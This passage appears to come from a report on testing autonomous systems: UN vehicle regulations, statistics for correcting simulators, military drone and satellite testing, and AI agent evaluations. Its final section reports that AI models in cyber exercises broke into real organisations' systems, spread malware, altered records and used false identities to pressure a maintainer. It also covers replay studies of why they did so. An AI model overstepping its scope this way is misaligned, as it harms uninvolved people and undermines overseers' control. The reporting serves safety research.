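In June 2022, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), discussed a second version of the method's main document, according to UNECE's *Working draft Guidelines and Recommendations concerning Safety Requirements for Automated Driving Systems* (2022). A 2022 EU act, published in EUR-Lex, already required manufacturers to supplement physical tests with documents showing that their systems posed no unreasonable risk. In November 2024, the forum endorsed broader guidelines on safety requirements and test methods, according to UNECE's *ADS* (automated driving systems).

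On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two regulations based on this work. They have the same technical content but differ in legal force (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, from the law blog Inside Global Tech, 2026). The global technical regulation is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals.

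Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation, and three abstained (UNECE, *ADS*, 2026). The UN Regulation must still get through an objection period that runs from 30 July until the end of January 2027.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development until the last vehicle leaves service. The law firm Sidley reports in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft required periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. At the van company, an auditor might ask who decides that a software version can leave the yard, and whether anyone watches the recordings of the safety operators, which Uber's supervisors rarely did.

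Manufacturers have to validate the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each environment suits its purpose. An amendment of 10 June, published by UNECE, requires them to document what each set of simulation tools is for and identify its limitations. The van company would have to record, for example, that its simulator models wet tarmac but not low sun. An authority could then reject a simulated result offered as evidence about driving at sunset.

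The company combines the results in a safety case, which has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. One claim might be that the vans stop for pedestrians at night. The evidence would be the yard runs and the shadow-mode logs of what pedestrians on the routes wear. The company would also have to explain why dummies in five outfits can represent those pedestrians. If that explanation is poor, neither set of data can make up for it.

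After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and investigate and report safety-relevant events. The vehicles must also store data about these events. The June amendments made it compulsory to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Such a recording would have covered the Tempe crash from the moment Uber's sensors first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Seven seconds after the event could be too short if the car stops and later moves again, as Cruise's did.

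### What the authority can test

Sidley reports that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or additional tests in addition to reviewing the file. Inside Global Tech expects them to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of this part of the UN Regulation, would let them choose scenarios based on the system's design, its operating conditions and the claims in the safety case. They could run virtual tests within the simulator's capabilities, and could test at or beyond the limits of the operating conditions. If the vans are approved only for dry weather, an assessor could hose down the yard and see whether a van detects the wet ground and stops.

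Confirmatory tests are best at catching false claims. An assessor who draws every scenario from the company's safety case will miss whatever the company missed, so some scenarios should come from elsewhere, such as other companies' crash reports.

### Why the rules set no pass mark

The driving requirements are qualitative. For instance, an automated system must not cause a collision and must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reports that one of the leaders of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

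London and Danks's argument against fixed-context standards is a good reason for this choice. The same rules apply to a delivery van that drives on only ten streets and a lorry on a motorway, but a test that is demanding for one may be irrelevant to the other.

However, the authority then has to judge an argument instead of checking a score, and people can disagree about whether the argument is good enough. Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, criticised the draft on this point, calling the comparison with a hypothetical human driver insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it.

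Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the careful driver as a "general concept" in response to this criticism. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because two reasonable approaches can give opposite results. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, 30 metres ahead of an automated van travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A human driver who takes one second to react would need about 34 metres to stop. A van that reacts slightly faster would still hit the pedestrian, but at a lower speed. However, a careful driver might have slowed down earlier because of the parked cars and avoided the emergency. The van therefore does better than the driver when reaction times are compared, but might do worse when crash rates are compared.

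Consumer Reports also warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The danger is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards. Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority reviews the safety case, which is a safeguard. But because countries recognise each other's approvals, a weak review in one country could allow a vehicle onto the roads in many others.

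Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, defends the approach in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He says the key features of the rules, to which his group's research contributed, are the safety case and continuous learning from deployment. Learning from deployment is valuable, but it finds a fault only after the public has been exposed to it. It also requires data on how much the systems are used. Consumer Reports asked for mileage to be reported because crash counts alone can't support an evaluation. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but sees them as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

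Some gaps are more basic. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in the UN Regulation with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). Japan raised the concern that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause when a system uses a single AI model for the whole driving task. The forum does not expect to vote on the guidance document until March 2027 (UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

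A few compulsory tests would help without replacing the safety case. In a Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles. As with Singapore's closed circuit, failing such a test would be informative even though passing it would prove little.

### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

A manufacturer that has to state its simulator's limitations can also measure their effect by running some scenes both in the simulator and in the real world. It can then use the differences to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated runs. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots that handle objects.

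The van company would draw a large number of night-time pedestrian scenes at random from the range it wants to make a claim about. It would then pick *n* of them, again at random, to stage in the yard as well as in the simulator. The corrected failure rate is

*R* = *S* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *sᵢ*).

*S* is the failure rate in the scenes that were only simulated. For each paired scene *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if the van failed in the yard and 0 if it passed, and *sᵢ* records the simulated result in the same way. The second term is the amount by which the simulator underestimated the failure rate in the paired scenes, and it is negative if the simulator overestimated that rate.

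Suppose the van fails 500 of 10,000 simulated scenes, so *S* is 5%. The company stages another 200 scenes both ways.

| | Failed in simulator | Passed in simulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed in yard** | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| **Passed in yard** | 1 | 185 | 186 |
| **Total** | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The correction is (14 − 8) / 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate is 8%, compared with 7% from the yard results alone. The corrected rate is higher because the 200 paired scenes happened to be slightly easy. The simulated van failed 4% of them, compared with 5% of the large sample.

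The 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the yard results alone. Without the simulator, the company would need about 325 yard runs instead of 200 to get the same precision, so the 10,000 simulations provide a useful but modest saving. Running a million simulations would add little precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

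How much the simulator helps depends on whether it fails the same scenes as the real van. Suppose there were still 8 failures in the simulator and 14 in the yard, but only one scene failed in both. The corrected rate would still be 8%, but the margin would grow to 4.4 points, wider than it would be without the simulator. A company that compared only the two failure rates would not notice this problem.

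A related method avoids this by giving the simulator less weight when its results follow reality less closely. *Sim2Val* (2025) tested it on real drives that a simulator had reconstructed from recordings. The researchers estimated how close the car came to other objects at intersections. With 138 paired events and 781 simulated ones, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events alone. The correlation between the simulated and real results was 0.995, which a simulator may not match when it invents scenes instead of reconstructing them. The test also measured distance, which carries more information than a pass or a fail.

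The correction also requires the paired scenes to be a random sample. If the company staged extra scenes near the boundary between pass and fail and put those pairs into the formula unadjusted, it would apply the simulator's worst errors to every scene. It should instead calculate separate corrections for boundary and routine scenes, then weight each by how often that kind of scene occurs.

Second, pairing helps little with very rare failures. If the van passed a million simulated scenes and all 200 paired scenes in both the simulator and the yard, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of scenes would produce a failure that the simulator misses. The 200 yard runs alone would support the same limit, by the zero-failure bound.

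*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the paired method for robots that do delicate work with their hands, so the method is not specific to driving. But it has no official role in approving vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones more widely have not yet settled how to grade a simulator's credibility and what safety margin to add for its errors.

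### Using earlier evidence to cut the road miles

The zero-failure bound does not account for what was known about a vehicle before the road test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes including this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an analyst assigns an initial probability to every possible crash rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can realistically know all the initial probabilities. In the conservative version, the analyst specifies only one or two of them and sets the rest to whatever values make the vehicle look least safe.

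Suppose the company's simulations, yard tests and shadow-mode logs give it a confidence θ that the vans' crash rate is at most ε. It wants to show that the rate is no higher than *p*, the human rate. After *K* miles without a crash, its confidence is at least

*C* = θ*e*^(−ε*K*) / [θ*e*^(−ε*K*) + (1 − θ)*e*^(−*pK*)].

The formula is pessimistic in where it puts the probability. If the vans are good, it assumes that they only just meet the target ε. If they are not, it assumes that they are only slightly worse than human drivers, which makes the shortfall hard to detect by driving them.

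The human rate in the IIHS study is 4.06 crashes per million miles, and ε here is a tenth of that rate. The zero-failure bound required about 740,000 miles without a crash.

| Confidence before the road test that the vans crash at most a tenth as often as human drivers | Crash-free miles needed to be 95% confident that they crash no more often |
|---|---|
| 90% | 204,000 |
| 80% | 426,000 |
| 50% | 806,000 |

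At 1,000 miles a day, the test in the first row takes about seven months instead of two years. At 50%, the test is no shorter, because the method assumes the worst case for everything the company doesn't claim to know.

The company's conclusion therefore depends on whether its initial 90% confidence is justified. Suppose that confidence came mainly from a simulator that left out low sun, and an informed outsider would have started at 50%. After 204,000 miles without a crash, the company would report 95% confidence, but the outsider would have only 68%. The crash-free record would be the same whether or not the 90% was justified, so the company could not discover its mistake from the road test.

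After a crash, the conservative method assumes that if the vans were good, they were so good that a crash was almost impossible, which makes the crash strong evidence that they aren't good. If the lowest crash rate the company considers possible is a thousandth of the human rate, one crash raises the requirement in the first row from 204,000 miles to about 1.9 million, compared with about 1.2 million under ordinary statistics. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with 43 deaths, where their method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

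This severity is reasonable in a method that lets a company drive fewer test miles. But it means the company shouldn't plan its schedule around the 204,000 miles. Even if its vans crashed at a tenth of the human rate, they would have an 8% chance of at least one crash over that distance.

The company also has to keep the two kinds of evidence separate. If shadow-mode logs have already helped raise its confidence to 90%, it can't count those miles again in *K*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines another weak point, the quality of the operating data. If a van failed to log a minor collision, those miles would wrongly count as collision-free.

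The regulator should therefore ask how the company arrived at its starting confidence, and recalculate with a lower one. If the vans qualify at 90% but fall far short at 80%, the decision depends on a judgement made before the road test began.

### When environments disagree

If the van passes a scene in simulation but fails it in the yard, averaging the two results would be a mistake, because combining a right answer with a wrong one still gives a wrong answer. The weakest-link rule avoids this by grading the claim no higher than the weakest evidence it depends on, but the company still has to find out why the results differ.

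The company should first check that both tests used the same software version, scene and scoring rule. Then it can ask whether chance explains the difference. In the table of paired runs, the van failed seven scenes only in the yard and one only in the simulator. If the simulator were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. This evidence is not conclusive, but the company should act on it, because wrongly trusting the simulator could injure someone, and unnecessary yard tests would only take some extra time.

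If the difference seems real, engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real ones until the results match, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their model car.

Which environment deserves more trust depends on the question, and it isn't always the more realistic one. Testers should trust the yard over the simulator on braking distance, and the shadow-mode logs over both on how often people step out from between parked cars. A fault that appears only in simulation may also be real. If the simulated van fails when a cyclist and a low sun coincide, and the yard tests included neither, the yard's clean record isn't evidence against that fault.

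An unexpected event in road testing can also weaken claims about other situations. If a van hits a kerb because the simulator modelled its steering badly, every other simulated result that depended on steering is in doubt, including the passes. This is another reason to record which evidence supports which claim.

Until the company explains the disagreement, it can narrow its claim. If the disagreement occurs only in low sun, the vans could stay at the depot for the first and last hours of daylight.

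SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering standards body's proposal for clarifying the UN rules, would make part of this compulsory. If an automated vehicle is in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that the final version deals with the causes. The proposal covers only collisions, so it would not apply if a van missed a dummy by ten centimetres in the yard after clearing it by two metres in every simulation. The company should decide before testing how large a disagreement between environments will delay its application, because that limit will be harder to set fairly once a launch date depends on it.

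## Testing military and space systems

The van company can check its simulator and yard tests against the streets where the vans will work. The designers of an armed drone can't make the same check in peacetime, because the drone is meant for use in war. Satellite engineers can test in orbit, but they get few flights, and a mistake there can lead to the loss of the spacecraft or scatter debris in the path of others.

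Weapons also face opponents who try to make them fail. Suppose a drone mistakes one vehicle marking in 10,000 for an enemy one. This would rarely matter on a test range, but an opponent who discovered the marking could paint it on civilian lorries and cause the error at will. The calculations for the vans assume that failures happen by chance at a steady rate, which is unsafe when an opponent can choose the conditions. US senator Gallego (2026) raised this danger in a letter asking how the Pentagon would prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

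Testers can't put civilians near a live weapon, so they have to use dummies and actors at a safe distance to test what matters most, whether the system can tell civilians from legitimate targets. Outsiders can rarely check the results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that months of questions to the Pentagon produced little information about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

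### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires those reviews. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to a summary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), people must be able to intervene if such a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the forces receive it.

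The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the directive's rules on testing. The main ones are:

- Testers put the hardware and software through realistic developmental and operational tests, and analyse any unanticipated behaviour that emerges.
- They repeatedly test whether the weapon can withstand cyberattacks.
- They confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data.
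- After the first operational test, they check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, that state gets its own tests.
- The service that owns the weapon watches for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

Under the last rule, a new enemy jammer could be enough reason to test again even if the software hasn't changed, whereas road permits rarely require new tests for an outside change alone.

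The directive doesn't specify how realistic a test must be, so the answer depends largely on who judges the test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office is independent of the services that buy weapons, decides how much follow-up testing a changed system needs. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The written requirements stayed the same, but the office now has fewer people to check whether tests meet them.

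The requirements may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. In DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego expresses concern about the "compressed" timetable. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one.

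The definitions in the new version will matter as much as its testing rules, because they determine which weapons go through the reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the current definitions rather than replacing them. Officials can also waive parts of the directive. Under a provision drafted in the U.S. Congress, the defence secretary would have to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. This requirement would also apply to any successor to the directive.

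Arms Control Today reports a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. This change also makes testing harder, because nobody can list all the lawful uses of a general model, whereas the company with the ten vans can test a claim about ten streets.

### Developmental and operational tests

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of the US Air Force, describes the two traditional stages of American military testing. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications and is safe to fly. In operational testing, representative military personnel try to accomplish a mission with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. For the drone, a developmental test might measure how often its camera recognises a tank at two kilometres. An operational test might show whether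 ordinary soldiers can use it to stop a column of tanks despite smoke and jamming.

A drone can pass a technical test but fail an operational one. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate with how it performs in operations. The two stages follow an order similar to London and Danks's phases, but operational tests usually take place on a range, so even the realistic stage is partly sanitized.

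An aircraft that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes can enter service. The National Academies conclude that this clear division between developmental and operational testing, which worked for most Air Force weapons for 70 years, fails for AI. Engineers have to retrain a model as conditions change, so it may need developmental testing again soon after passing its operational test.

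One Air Force wing alone flies more than 1,900 test missions a year, but the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and keeping it up to date. The few examples the study's committee knew of, such as Project Maven, added AI outside the usual acquisition process to major programmes that the forces were already using. The study endorses an earlier commission's call to make testing continuous and to monitor systems' behaviour in operation.

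Testers also need to know which systems contain AI, or they won't know which ones need special tests for it. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), reports that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre had counted several hundred that did. Programme managers may have had budgetary or political reasons to keep quiet.

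### What a range can't supply

The hardest cases in the roadmap are systems "too dangerous to test live, but too difficult to simulate credibly". A swarm of armed drones might be one, since a live test could kill somebody and a simulation would have to predict how dozens of drones react to one another and to an enemy. Porter and colleagues want regular joint exercises where testers can look for behaviour that emerges only when several autonomous systems and people interact.

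Testers can mix real and simulated elements, as Feng and colleagues did when they surrounded a real car with virtual traffic. Testers could fly a real drone over an empty range while a computer feeds it simulated tanks, though they couldn't learn from these how real crews would hide. CNAS says that safety rules for tests should account for the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew. On an empty range, testers can risk a crash to find out whether a drone will recover.

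If the manufacturer treats its decision software as proprietary, testers too may be unable to see how the system reaches decisions, and then they can't judge how it would behave in situations they did not test. Porter and colleagues say this has already happened with several systems. They recommend that the government obtain rights to the software and to the data it generates.

One proposal for systems that are hard to certify is to copy the training of junior doctors. A system trains in all its skills, but the armed forces at first use only the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with the others. A drone, for example, might begin by finding vehicles and showing them to an operator, who decides whether to attack, while its log records which ones it would have attacked on its own. If the logged decisions are sound, supervisors can gradually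 let the system use more of its skills.

In shadow mode, a weapon's targeting decisions are recorded but not carried out. This would reveal that a drone had selected a tractor as a target, but only if someone later established that the vehicle was a tractor. Testers know what every target is on a range but often don't in the field, so each exercise needs people who record where the real vehicles were.

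### War as a test environment

In July 2025 Brave1, a technology organisation set up by the Ukrainian government, opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine to foreign arms developers. A company sends its product and trains soldiers online. Ukrainian units then use the product at the front and report back to the company.

Testing at the front involves real jamming, bad weather, tired operators and an enemy trying to win. If a drone gets lost when jamming blocks its satellite signal, soldiers will find out quickly, however well it did on a range. They will also learn whether they can repair it in a trench. For a basic judgement of whether a weapon is useful, a few weeks at the front may be better evidence than a long series of range tests.

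Combat is a much worse place to measure how often the weapon fails. Suppose a unit launches 200 drones, 120 keep their video link until impact, and 96 of those hit the intended target. The company could report a success rate of 80%, but nobody knows what happened to the other 80 drones. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if they all missed, to 88%, if they all hit. They probably hit less often than the drones that kept their link, because jamming that cuts the video may also disrupt navigation. Soldiers may also save a new drone for clear days and easy targets, which would raise its success rate.

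Mistakes about who was hit are even harder to count. A video can show that a drone hit a lorry without showing who was inside, and the unit may never reach the site to check. The lack of reported civilian casualties is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Porter and colleagues recommend building data recorders into autonomous systems so that testers can learn from exercises and real missions. This would help with drones that return, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder, so it has to transmit its data first. The National Academies point out that many units near the front won't have fast connections. A company could at least ask for the number of launches, which it needs to calculate a success rate, along with the time and place of each launch, the software version, and the reason for each attack.

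Battlefield results also go out of date. Porter and colleagues advise testers to measure how quickly opponents find a weakness and how quickly their own side can respond. If the enemy takes six weeks each time to learn to defeat the drone, and the company takes another twelve to fix it, the drone works a third of the time. If the company cuts its response to four weeks, it works 60% of the time. Testers could not see this difference in a hit rate from the first month.

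A country under invasion can reasonably argue that waiting for better evidence also costs lives. This is a good argument for trying a drone that might miss, but a weaker one for trying a drone that might choose the wrong target, since the people at risk include civilians who, like the cyclist on the vans' route, never agreed to the test. The junior-doctor approach therefore suits the front well. Soldiers could use the drone's navigation and cameras in real conditions while an operator still decides whether to attack.

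### The duty to review new weapons

The same law applies to a combat mission whether or not it is called a test. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Ukraine, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

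The duty to review a weapon arises while a state is developing or acquiring it, so the review has to come before the first attack. To judge an autonomous drone, lawyers need to know how reliably it distinguishes soldiers from civilians in combat, but the most realistic data would come from the combat use they have not yet approved.

Because Article 36 covers the circumstances in which a weapon would be used, reviewers could use range data to approve the drone only against armoured vehicles in an area that civilians have left, and consider wider uses as evidence accumulates. This is the same idea as the revisable list of permissions in *Dynamic Certification*. Commanders would still have to check before each attack that the civilians really had left.

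Article 36 doesn't say when a software update turns an old weapon into a new one. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to review weapons during rapid innovation, and treats Ukraine as the familiar example of how fast battlefield technology changes. Fully reviewing every update would leave soldiers with software the enemy has already learned to defeat, but a single review at the start would soon be out of date. The directive's rule about new operating states is a sensible compromise. An update that lets the drone attack a new type of target should get another legal review, but a repair to its radio usually doesn't need one.

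### Guardrails that keep a test going

The main problem in orbit is that there are few tests. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which engineers don't trust autonomous systems enough to test them extensively, because too little testing has been done to establish that trust.

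The team tested a neural network that steers a small satellite. The network had to point a sensor in a required direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests with the flight processor connected to a simulator, and eight that added the hardware that controls the satellite's orientation. The processor tests exposed an error in how the software calculated its commands and showed that it sent them too often for the satellite to settle between turns.

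In orbit, the satellite turned its sensor away as the Sun approached. Its orientation mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the simulations, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team ran these simulations after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position, so the match is better evidence of the accuracy of the simulator's physics than of how precisely the team could have predicted the flight. Pointing is also one of the safer things to test, less risky than steering a satellite close to another one.

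Engineers usually protect a satellite by switching it to a safe mode when something looks wrong. This ends the test close to the limit, where Hobbs and colleagues say the data are most valuable. They recommend guardrails that let the test continue. A guardrail sits between the network and the satellite, passes safe commands through unchanged, and corrects unsafe ones with as little change as possible.

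In a simplified version, let *h* be the sensor's angle from the Sun minus 45 degrees, so that *h* is the remaining margin. The network requests a turning rate *u*₀. The guardrail picks the permitted rate *u* that makes (*u* − *u*₀)² as small as possible, subject to

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*ah*,

where *a* is a constant that engineers choose. If *a* is 0.1 per second and the margin is 10 degrees, the sensor may move towards the Sun at no more than 1 degree a second. At a margin of 1 degree, it may move at only 0.1. If the network asks for 3 degrees a second with 10 degrees left, the guardrail allows 1 and the test goes on. The sensor can get very close to the limit but can't cross it, as long as the measurements are correct and the satellite can carry out the command.

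The analyst then has the same problem as with a safety operator, because a clean record results from the network and the guardrail together. Suppose a satellite completes 100 runs without its sensor crossing the limit, and the guardrail changed commands in 30 of them. Engineers replay those 30 runs in simulation without the guardrail, and the sensor crosses the limit in 12.

| What the analyst wants to know | Evidence | Conclusion |
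|---|---|---|
| How often the network and guardrail together cross the limit | 0 of 100 runs | Less than 3% of runs, with 95% confidence |
| How often the network alone would cross it | 12 of 100 runs, by replay | About 12%, if the simulator is right |
| How often the guardrail fails when the network needs it | 0 of 12 runs | Less than 22%, with 95% confidence |

The third figure is the weakest, although the guardrail makes the network safe to use. To strengthen that figure, engineers would need more runs where the network gets into trouble, which they can create in simulation by making the network request unsafe turns. The other 18 corrections were unnecessary for safety, and in use such corrections could keep the sensor away from its target.

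A guardrail is easier to study than a human operator because it can record both the command it received and the command it passed on. But once the guardrail corrects a command, the satellite is somewhere the network alone would not have taken it, so only the part of each run before the first correction shows how the network behaves by itself.

Hobbs and colleagues credit the network with avoiding the Sun but leave the analysis of the guardrail's performance to future work, so their published results don't show how much each contributed to safety in orbit. They also report on a separate "watchdog" program, which predicts from the network's internal activity when its performance will drop. In the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the sensor moved too far from its target, which is promising but is only one event.

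For weapons, guardrails work best on limits that engineers can express as numbers. A guardrail could keep a drone inside a test range or away from the coordinates of a hospital. A rule against attacking civilians is harder to enforce because the guardrail would have to recognise civilians, and the testers are still trying to find out whether the drone can do that.

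## Testing software agents on isolated and live networks

A software agent is usually a large language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it act on computers. Unlike a physical test range, which engineers can mark on a map, a computer test is bounded by network settings. If one of them is wrong, the agent can cross the boundary with an ordinary network request.

Suppose the van company wants an agent to rearrange deliveries by email. It can build an isolated copy of its booking system and have another model write replies from invented shopkeepers. The copy is as easy to reset and rerun as a driving simulator, and it can run exactly the same software as the real system, whereas the simulator only approximates wet tarmac. But real shopkeepers write angry half-sentences, change their minds and forward messages to strangers, which the model may not reproduce. With live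 access, testers can see how the agent treats real shopkeepers, but its mistakes can also affect them.

In 2026, agents harmed or tried to deceive outsiders both in tests that were supposed to be isolated and in one where testers deliberately gave them internet access.

### Tests that were isolated only on paper

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve secret data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope.

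| Model | How its written reasoning treated the outside systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | As simulated | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
| **Internal research model** | As part of a replica of the whole internet | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
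| **Claude Opus 4.7** (four runs) | As a real company that was part of the exercise | Copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | As part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's system and read one person's data | It used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic found the cases by searching old records. Its first search covered about 141,000 runs and found three cases, but it missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January and wasn't discovered until August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

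In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems for only 1% of its actions.

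The researchers then replayed parts of the runs with edited records to see what would have changed the models' behaviour. At one point in the Mythos 5 run, the model's output mentioned that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, which rose to 88% when the records included stronger signs of a real internet. With or without those signs, the model went ahead in about 45% of replays. Adding a line that explicitly stated the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

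Prohibitions changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than proof that the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with added proof that the business was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. A reminder of the exercise's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier.

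The internal research model may have stopped by luck. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to complete their tasks. It found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to hide evidence. It also acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. The replays support the finding of biased reasoning, but they begin partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing what it had already started.

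### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. It ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, again without the developers' filters.

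In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the tests within an hour.

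In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly made the task look impossible within its limits. That doesn't fully explain the overstepping, because Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had what it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it didn't think models trained to behave well would need that instruction.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. The underlying rate for this set-up would probably lie between 10% and 36% if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Testers can prevent this kind of carryover on an isolated network by wiping it between runs, which isn't possible on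 the internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own replay experiment. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the test software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was live. They then let Mythos 5 continue. Another model invented the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

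With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued or prepared the attack in each of 25 replays. When the researchers stopped it and asked, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

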